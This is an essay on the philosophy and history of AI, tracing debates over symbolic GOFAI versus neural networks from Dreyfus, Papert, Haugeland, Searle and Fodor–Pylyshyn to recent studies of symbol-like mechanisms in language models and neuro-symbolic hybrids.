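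Skilled people may still be following rules unconsciously, and how a skill feels is weak evidence about what produces it. Newell and Simon argued that the main evidence for their hypothesis was the absence of specific competing explanations. For a while Dreyfus's only alternative was a vague suggestion about holograms in the brain, which he later admitted was implausible. Connectionism gave him a better one, because a network can learn from examples how to respond to situations without anyone writing rules for it. Newell and Simon could no longer argue from the lack of alternatives, but this didn't establish that human skills work the same way. Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved GOFAI impossible.

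### Replies from inside AI

Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, had answered Dreyfus's first papers in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of two habitual mistakes. The first, the "unthinkable fallacy", was to conclude that no procedure could do a task because he couldn't think of one. The second, the "superhuman human fallacy", was to demand more of machines than people can manage. For example, Dreyfus had objected that a machine betting on horses would sometimes overlook a decisive fact, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod. Papert answered that people overlook such things too.

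Dreyfus had also complained that computers take too long to search enormous lists. Papert pointed out that nobody reads the whole telephone directory to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order. Dreyfus had thought it circular that words get their meaning from a context which itself depends on the words. Papert compared this to the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, which can be solved together to give x = 100 and y = 1 without settling either unknown first. He also arranged a chess game in which Dreyfus, who had written that no program could play even amateur chess, lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT.

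Papert was right that the circle need not be vicious and that Dreyfus drew large conclusions from small, early programs. But Papert's examples don't solve the relevance problem. Alphabetical order helps you find a number from a name, but to find a name from a number, as Papert himself noted, you have to read half the directory on average. Nobody can predict what kind of question about boxes a translation program will need answered, so no single ordering of its facts will always help. The two equations are easy to solve because somebody has already written down everything relevant to the answer.

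Later researchers changed how symbolic programs reason. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Non-monotonic logics, which McCarthy and others developed from around 1980, let a program assume that a box is of normal size and withdraw the assumption when it learns about the microfilm. Probabilistic methods replace the assumption with degrees of belief. Suppose "pen" means a writing pen four times as often as a playpen, but a box is a thousand times as likely to be in a playpen as in a writing pen. The odds for the playpen are then 1,000 to 4, or 250 to 1. If news of the microfilm makes the box equally likely to be in either, the odds become 4 to 1 for the writing pen.

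This is an improvement, because the program can now revise a conclusion for a good reason. But the methods help it use relevant facts more than they help it find them. The program still has to connect microfilm with the sizes of boxes, and a programmer who hasn't thought of spies won't have supplied that connection.

### Perception, skill and the body

In a 2006 interview, Haugeland said he didn't know of any argument that GOFAI could not possibly solve the problem. Judging from how the research had gone, he thought the symbol-manipulation approach had turned out to be misguided. He also thought its failure to deal with perception and sophisticated skills was "ultimately more telling than the combinatorial explosion."

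Because GOFAI grew out of symbol manipulation, its researchers concentrated on language and treated seeing and handling things as mere input and output for the real work. Haugeland thought they did so mainly because nobody had any serious idea how to build such skills. Dreyfus gave a related reason in his chapter on the body: people who expected a computer to be intelligent needed a theory of intelligence in which having a body made no difference. Haugeland thought the omission affected language too, because language and other human abilities, such as reading maps, building machines and maintaining social customs, depend on each other so closely that neither could exist in its present form alone.

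Haugeland's 1981 essay described "transducers" that turn events into tokens and tokens into movements, the kind of input and output he later criticized. In *Mind embodied and embedded* (1995), he argued that human beings have no such boundary between a thinking part and the rest. He used Herbert Simon's test, under which two things are separate components if the interaction between them is slight and simple compared with what happens inside each.

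Simon had described an ant whose winding path across a beach owes its complexity to the beach. Haugeland replied, in a passage reproduced in *from Having Thought* (2008), that if the ant constantly responds to the details of the surface, we have to treat ant and beach as one unit to understand the path. He thought the same of a person's mind and fingers, because the nerves between them carry a great many signals with no simple structure. He called this relationship "intimacy" and limited it to cases where the interaction is that close, so he made no such claim about the liver, for instance.

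The mind can be intimately tied to things outside the body. Haugeland said he gets from Berkeley to San Jose by picking the right road, staying on it and getting off at the end. The road provides much of the guidance he would otherwise need from a map in his head, so he counted it as part of the system that finds the way.

If Haugeland was right that no clear boundary separates the mind from the body, a formal system is a poor model of a mind, because a formal system is self-contained. But a large flow of signals between two things doesn't rule out a boundary between them. A camera sends a huge amount of data through its cable, and you can still unplug it and attach another. Haugeland's argument also requires that nerve signals have no stable structure that a replacement part could use, and only research on nerves can settle that.

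### How the predictions turned out

Current language models routinely resolve ambiguities like the one in Bar-Hillel's sentence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question.

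Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. This fits Haugeland's view that perception was the more serious difficulty. The questions don't test skilled action, which was the other half of his complaint. In the 1960s, Dreyfus doubted that a robot with a mechanical hand would manage ping-pong when it took minutes to pick up a block. Papert replied that the same robot had caught a ball thrown to it, which it could do because a ball is easy for a machine to see. So a computer can control at least some quick movements, but catching a ball is a small part of the skill Haugeland had in mind.

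Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong about what any imaginable program could do. Dreyfus was also wrong in the 1960s when he said that digital computers could not produce such intelligent behaviour, since these models run on digital computers. But the models are networks that learned from enormous numbers of examples, and nobody gave them a list of facts about boxes and a rule for choosing among those facts. Their success refutes the claim that machines in general face this limit, but it doesn't vindicate the hand-written symbol systems that Haugeland and the later Dreyfus criticized. Those systems never solved the relevance problem, and researchers made progress by training networks instead.

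### Behaving well without understanding

As machines behave better, the poor substitute strategy gets weaker, and critics have to rely more on the hollow shell strategy. Its best-known example is the Chinese room, which Searle introduced in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). His target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program can answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

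Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He doesn't know that they are background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story. He also has rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing back other symbols. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since he has everything the computer has.

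In 2006 Haugeland agreed that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese, but thought this was "quite beside the point." Searle plays the part of the processor, and nobody had suggested that the processor would understand. The hope was that the whole system could, which includes the processor, the rules and the stored knowledge. On the GOFAI account, the part that moves the symbols is supposed to ignore their meanings, so a supporter would expect Searle not to understand them.

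Searle had already answered this reply in 1980. He argued that if he memorized the rules and symbols and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that his brain would now be running a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle thinks this assumes the point at issue, because the only evidence that the second system understands is its good answers. His complaint is fair, but his own argument assumes that he would share any understanding that occurred in him, and the thought experiment doesn't prove either assumption.

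Another hollow shell argument is that a computer's tokens have only borrowed meaning, like the words in a book. It concerns intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define in *Intentionality* as "aboutness": a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything. Smoke signals and writing are about things only because people give them meanings. Haugeland called this kind of intentionality derivative, and called intentionality "original" if it doesn't come from something else that already has it.

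In 1981 Haugeland doubted that this would apply to a really good robot. A book doesn't act on what is written in it, whereas a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met contrary evidence, so it would be hard to deny that the opinions were its own. He gave a similar reply to people who think a machine couldn't mean anything because nothing matters to it. He thought it would be very difficult to call a robot unfeeling if the remark seemed to hurt its feelings. He also thought nobody understood consciousness well enough to say that semantic engines couldn't have it.

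By 2006 Haugeland had taken the stricter view that a thought can be about something only if it can be wrong because of how the thing itself is. Scientists make claims that experiments might contradict, and someone who "didn't give a damn" about a contradiction couldn't be a scientist. Scientists are responsible for resolving the contradiction within their theory, which they can usually do. When they can't, they are responsible for considering whether to give up the whole theory. Haugeland thought that the kind of original intentionality we know only in humans depends on people who can take both sorts of responsibility.

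He was "quite confident" that computational machines couldn't do so. A person can refuse to follow a rule on grounds of conscience, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He considered the reply that conscience is just a person's highest-priority program, and called it absurd and "even vile."

One objection is that a machine might come to take responsibility. In 1981 Haugeland insisted that one physical object can be different machines at different levels of description. A computer's circuits have to execute their instructions, but a person's neurons have to follow the laws of chemistry too, and he didn't think this prevents the person from refusing an order. So the way the circuits work doesn't show that a machine running on them could never take a stand. Haugeland needed a reason why responsibility can arise from such parts in people but not in computers,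 and he didn't give one in the interview.

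## Neural networks, language models and hybrids measured against the definition

Haugeland named GOFAI just as connectionism was drawing younger researchers away from it, and in his 1996 essay *What Is Mind Design?* he contrasted it with "new-fangled AI". AI includes more than symbols and networks, though people often write as if those were the only two camps. Boden also counts evolutionary programming and several kinds of robotics, and some systems combine symbols with networks. Haugeland's definition is a better way to sort these systems. His two claims were about people, but we can also ask whether a machine acts intelligently because it reasons, and whether its reasoning is the automatic manipulation of internal symbols.

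### Two research programmes

Networks are about as old as symbolic programs. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes two groups that formed in the 1950s. Newell and Simon's group used computers to manipulate symbols and took problem solving as the model of intelligence, while the other group simulated neurons and took learning as the model. The second group's leading figure, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, thought it would be hard to specify intelligent behaviour formally and easier to build a device that could acquire it. His perceptron was a network that learned to sort patterns into classes. Both groups exaggerated. Simon announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create, and Rosenblatt announced a machine "capable of having original ideas."

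By 1970 hardly anyone in AI was working on networks. The immediate cause was *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Minsky and Papert, whose laboratory at MIT competed with the perceptron groups for funding. They proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections is very bad at some simple tasks, such as telling whether an odd number of points are on.

The difficulty appears with just two points. Suppose a unit switches on when its total input is greater than a threshold *t*, and the points add *a* and *b* to the total when they are on. To detect that exactly one point is on, *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*, but *a + b* must not be. The unit must also stay off when both points are off, so *t* can't be negative. These conditions contradict each other, because two numbers greater than a non-negative *t* always add up to more than *t*. A second layer solves the problem. If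 each point adds 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an intermediate unit subtracts 2 when both points are on, the total is 1 for one point and 0 for none or both.

Minsky and Papert's proofs didn't cover multilayer networks. They offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to such networks would be "sterile", but most of the field took the matter as settled. The Dreyfuses blame a philosophical prejudice in favour of breaking everything into context-free elements. Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking that prejudice for two decades, so he wasn't a neutral historian. The brothers also give a more ordinary reason, which is that perceptrons needed an immense amount of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems. They add that neither Haugeland nor Boden mentioned Rosenblatt in their histories of AI.

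### Knowledge without a symbol for each thing

A simple network might have two input units and one output unit, with connections of strengths 12 and 8. The output is the first input times 12 plus the second input times 8. If we represent a dog by the inputs 1 and 1, the output is 20. If we represent a cat by 1 and −1, the output is 4. These are reasonable figures for the animals' weights in kilograms, but neither 12 nor 8 stands for a dog, a cat or a weight. Changing either strength changes both answers. Nobody has to choose the strengths by hand, because a learning procedure can start with random ones, compare the output with the right answer and adjust each connection slightly to reduce the error.

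In a well-known 1986 example, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on English verbs and their past tenses. It learned how strongly each kind of verb ending goes with each kind of past-tense ending, without being given the rule "add -ed". Given a new verb, it produced the form that had gone most often with similar endings in training.

Someone who thinks the mind works like a neural network denies Haugeland's second claim, that reasoning is internal symbol manipulation. They can still accept his first, that intelligence depends on reasoning, because networks might reason in some other way. The Dreyfuses reject both claims, since they think most everyday skill involves no reasoning.

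A system can lack written rules and still be GOFAI. In their defence of symbols, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that an engineer can wire a symbol-manipulating machine's whole program into its circuits. The machine's rules can then be implicit, but it still needs explicit symbols to work on. Whether a network manipulates symbols therefore depends on whether its internal states have parts that stand for things, and whether its processes respond to how those parts fit together.

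### John and the girl

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionist networks had no such structure and that this disqualified them as theories of the mind. Their main argument goes as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this property of thought systematicity.
2. If thoughts consist of reusable parts, this is just what we should expect, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different order.
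3. If each thought were a single unit without parts, it would be a mystery. People could have one thought and lack the other, as a tourist can memorize one sentence from a phrase book without learning the next.
4. So thoughts have parts, and a theory of the mind has to include them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn believed their argument applied to animals as well. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted that this was an empirical question, but said they were prepared to bet on it.

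A connectionist could answer that a network can have structured states too. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to this, but they thought such a network would only implement a symbol system, in a way that psychologists could ignore much as they ignore a computer's wiring. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it without offering an alternative to symbols.

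The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that they had overlooked a third possibility, in which a network represents the parts of a thought without storing them separately. His method gives a list of numbers to each "filler", such as John, and to each "role", such as the one who loves. To put a filler in a role, you multiply each number in the filler's list by each number in the role's list, and then you add up the results for the whole thought. Suppose John is (2, 1), the girl is (1, 3), the lover role is (1, 1) and the beloved role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two thoughts are:

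| | John loves the girl | The girl loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Lover | John: (2, 2, 1, 1) | The girl: (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Beloved | The girl: (1, −1, 3, −3) | John: (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The sums differ, so the network can distinguish the thoughts. It can also recover their parts. Adding the numbers in each pair of the first thought and halving the result gives the lover: (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the lover is (2, 1), or John. Subtracting instead of adding gives (1, 3), the girl. But no number in (3, 1, 4, −2) represents John alone, because each combines one of his numbers with one of the girl's.

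Smolensky concluded that networks can have a new form of constituent structure, and that connectionists should develop it instead of just implementing the old one. Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters could answer that a network is a symbol system if you can recover "John" and "the girl" from it. Whether it is one depends on how exactly symbolic rules describe its behavior. If the rules predict everything the network does apart from breakdowns, it merely implements them, but the symbols are an approximation if it regularly departs from the rules in ways that only its numerical values explain.

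### Symbols that nobody programmed

In the 1980s the dispute was about what people could design a network to do. Researchers can now look inside networks that learned from data and check whether they contain anything like symbols.

One test comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of combining networks with symbols. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of made-up syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga"). The infants could then distinguish ABA from ABB in new syllables, so they weren't just remembering particular sounds. Marcus took this as evidence that the mind has variables like A and B, which can stand for any syllable.

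Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a written version of the task to Llama3-70B, an open language model. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and a third without its last item, all made from random English tokens (words or parts of words). The model completed 95% of them correctly. The researchers then studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and found three groups that did the work:

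- Heads in the early layers convert each token into something like a variable, according to which other tokens in the example it matches.
- Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which variable comes next.
- Heads in the late layers find the token that the variable stands for in the current example.

To test this account, they ran the model on an ABA prompt and an ABB prompt and copied the activity of particular heads from one run into the other. This shifted the model's answer toward the one the copied variable would give. When they disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads were disabled.

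The variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the heads in the first two groups also kept some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. So by the test of exactness, Llama only approximates a symbol system, and the evidence comes from one very simple task.

Marcus and others had argued that a network needs built-in machinery for symbols to reason abstractly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that networks trained from scratch on a similar task developed symbolic mechanisms without special architecture. Networks that saw few tokens and few rules relied on simple statistics at first, and developed the symbolic solution only with further training. The emergence of these mechanisms is evidence against the need for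 built-in machinery, but it supports the idea that abstract reasoning uses symbols of some kind.

Smolensky's own proposal has also held up well. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, looked for fillers and roles in networks that nobody had designed to use them. They wrote an equation that combined fillers and roles by Smolensky's method, fitted it to a network's internal states, and then replaced those states with the equation's results. This hardly changed the behaviour of the networks they tested, which included seven language models. When they moved "clever" to a different role in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

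The equation even worked for new combinations, handling sentences with "scientist" as the subject after being fitted only to sentences where "scientist" was never the subject. Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that some connectionists treated "John as lover" and "John as beloved" as unrelated units, and a network of that sort couldn't have passed this test. However, the language models were doing arithmetic, logic, coding and language tasks, and symbols have always worked best in those areas. The result provides little evidence about perception or physical skill.

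In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that people's ability to combine ideas and produce new sentences no longer shows that human thought runs on symbols. Psychologists used to treat this ability as evidence that the mind is symbolic, but neural networks now have it too. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found in none of its training sentences. Griffiths and colleagues would still use symbols to describe the problems that minds have to solve, but would use networks to explain how minds solve them. Two of the five authors also worked on the studies that found symbol-like mechanisms inside networks. Those findings are compatible with the paper's argument, because direct inspection can find symbols in a system even when its behaviour doesn't prove they are there.

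Even a complete account of Llama wouldn't tell us how infants recognize ABA. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) contrasts connectionists before and after about 2010. The earlier ones built models to explore what a theory implied, and accepted that a good fit to the data never proves a model true. Guest and Martin find that the later ones tend to treat accurate prediction as understanding. By the older standard, which seems right here, Yang's experiments show one way to do the task, but testing Haugeland's claims about people requires evidence from people.

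### Whether language models count

The General Problem Solver clearly fits the definition. It compared a symbolic description of its situation with a description of its goal and searched for an operation that would reduce the difference. Language models are harder to classify, because they contain symbols at some levels of description and perhaps not at others.

A language model runs on a digital computer, which is an automatic formal system. If rule-governed manipulation of tokens is enough for GOFAI, then a language model qualifies. But the tokens at that level stand for numbers, such as the strengths of connections, and a better reading is that GOFAI requires symbols that stand for what the system is reasoning about. The digital hardware is then irrelevant. A computer that simulates a hurricane also manipulates tokens by rules, but this doesn't mean that hurricanes reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn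 made the converse point about the VAX, a computer of their time. Its circuits are a network of elements that switch when their input reaches a threshold, but this doesn't make the VAX a connectionist machine.

The tokens in a language model's text have ordinary meanings. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering might write that the box is 60 centimetres wide, then use that sentence as input in reaching the conclusion that the box won't fit in a fountain pen. This resembles Haugeland's idea of reasoning more than anything in the 1986 past-tense network does. But the model still produces each word by calculating with billions of numbers, and nobody can restate that calculation as rules about boxes and pens. The answer may also depend on calculations that the written steps leave out.

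### Hybrids

A neuro-symbolic system combines a learned network with explicit symbols and rules. Some of the most impressive recent examples are in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with the company's language model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

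A network chooses the moves and a formal system, the checker, rejects illegal ones, as in Haugeland's two-part game-playing machine. The checker needs no information about prime numbers, because its rules preserve truth. It also doesn't matter whether a step came from reasoning or a lucky guess. People still have to interpret the formal statement to confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The method works only where exact rules define success.

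AlexNot is a symbolic system with no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) and built it for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot runs an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers, for a short program that reproduces the examples with few errors. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and together the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

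These two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them doesn't measure what the network added. Large commercial models score much higher on ARC-AGI-2, though with far more computing power than the contest allows. The puzzles also suit a symbolic program unusually well, because their rules use only a few basic ideas, such as movement, counting and sameness. The designers have thus excluded most of the facts that make it hard to judge what is relevant in everyday situations.

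Here is how the systems compare:

| System | Does it act intelligently because it reasons? | Is its reasoning internal symbol manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | Yes, on its puzzles | Yes, by design |
| Past-tense network | No, it matches patterns of sound | No |
| Language model answering directly | On some tasks | Approximately, in the cases studied |
| Language model writing out steps | More clearly | Partly: the steps are symbols, but a network chooses them |
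| Language model with Lean | Yes, in mathematics | The checking is, but the search is only partly |
| AlexNot | Yes, on its puzzles | Yes, by design |

Marcus and other supporters of hybrids argue that a good system needs both networks, which are flexible but unreliable, and symbolic programs, which are rigorous but brittle. The proof checker Lean is strong evidence for this where we need a guarantee, since a network can be confident in a proof that is wrong. Supporters of learning at scale can reply that networks develop symbol-like mechanisms without being given them when a task requires them. Also, for most subjects, nobody knows which rules to write. The two sides are closer than they sound, because a network trained entirely on data can still write a program and run it.

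They differ more over how much data a learner should need. Griffiths and colleagues report that language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on a human-sized amount of text have a much less impressive command of language. Special training can give a network some of the assumptions that help people learn from a few examples, but that training usually involves a great many practice tasks.
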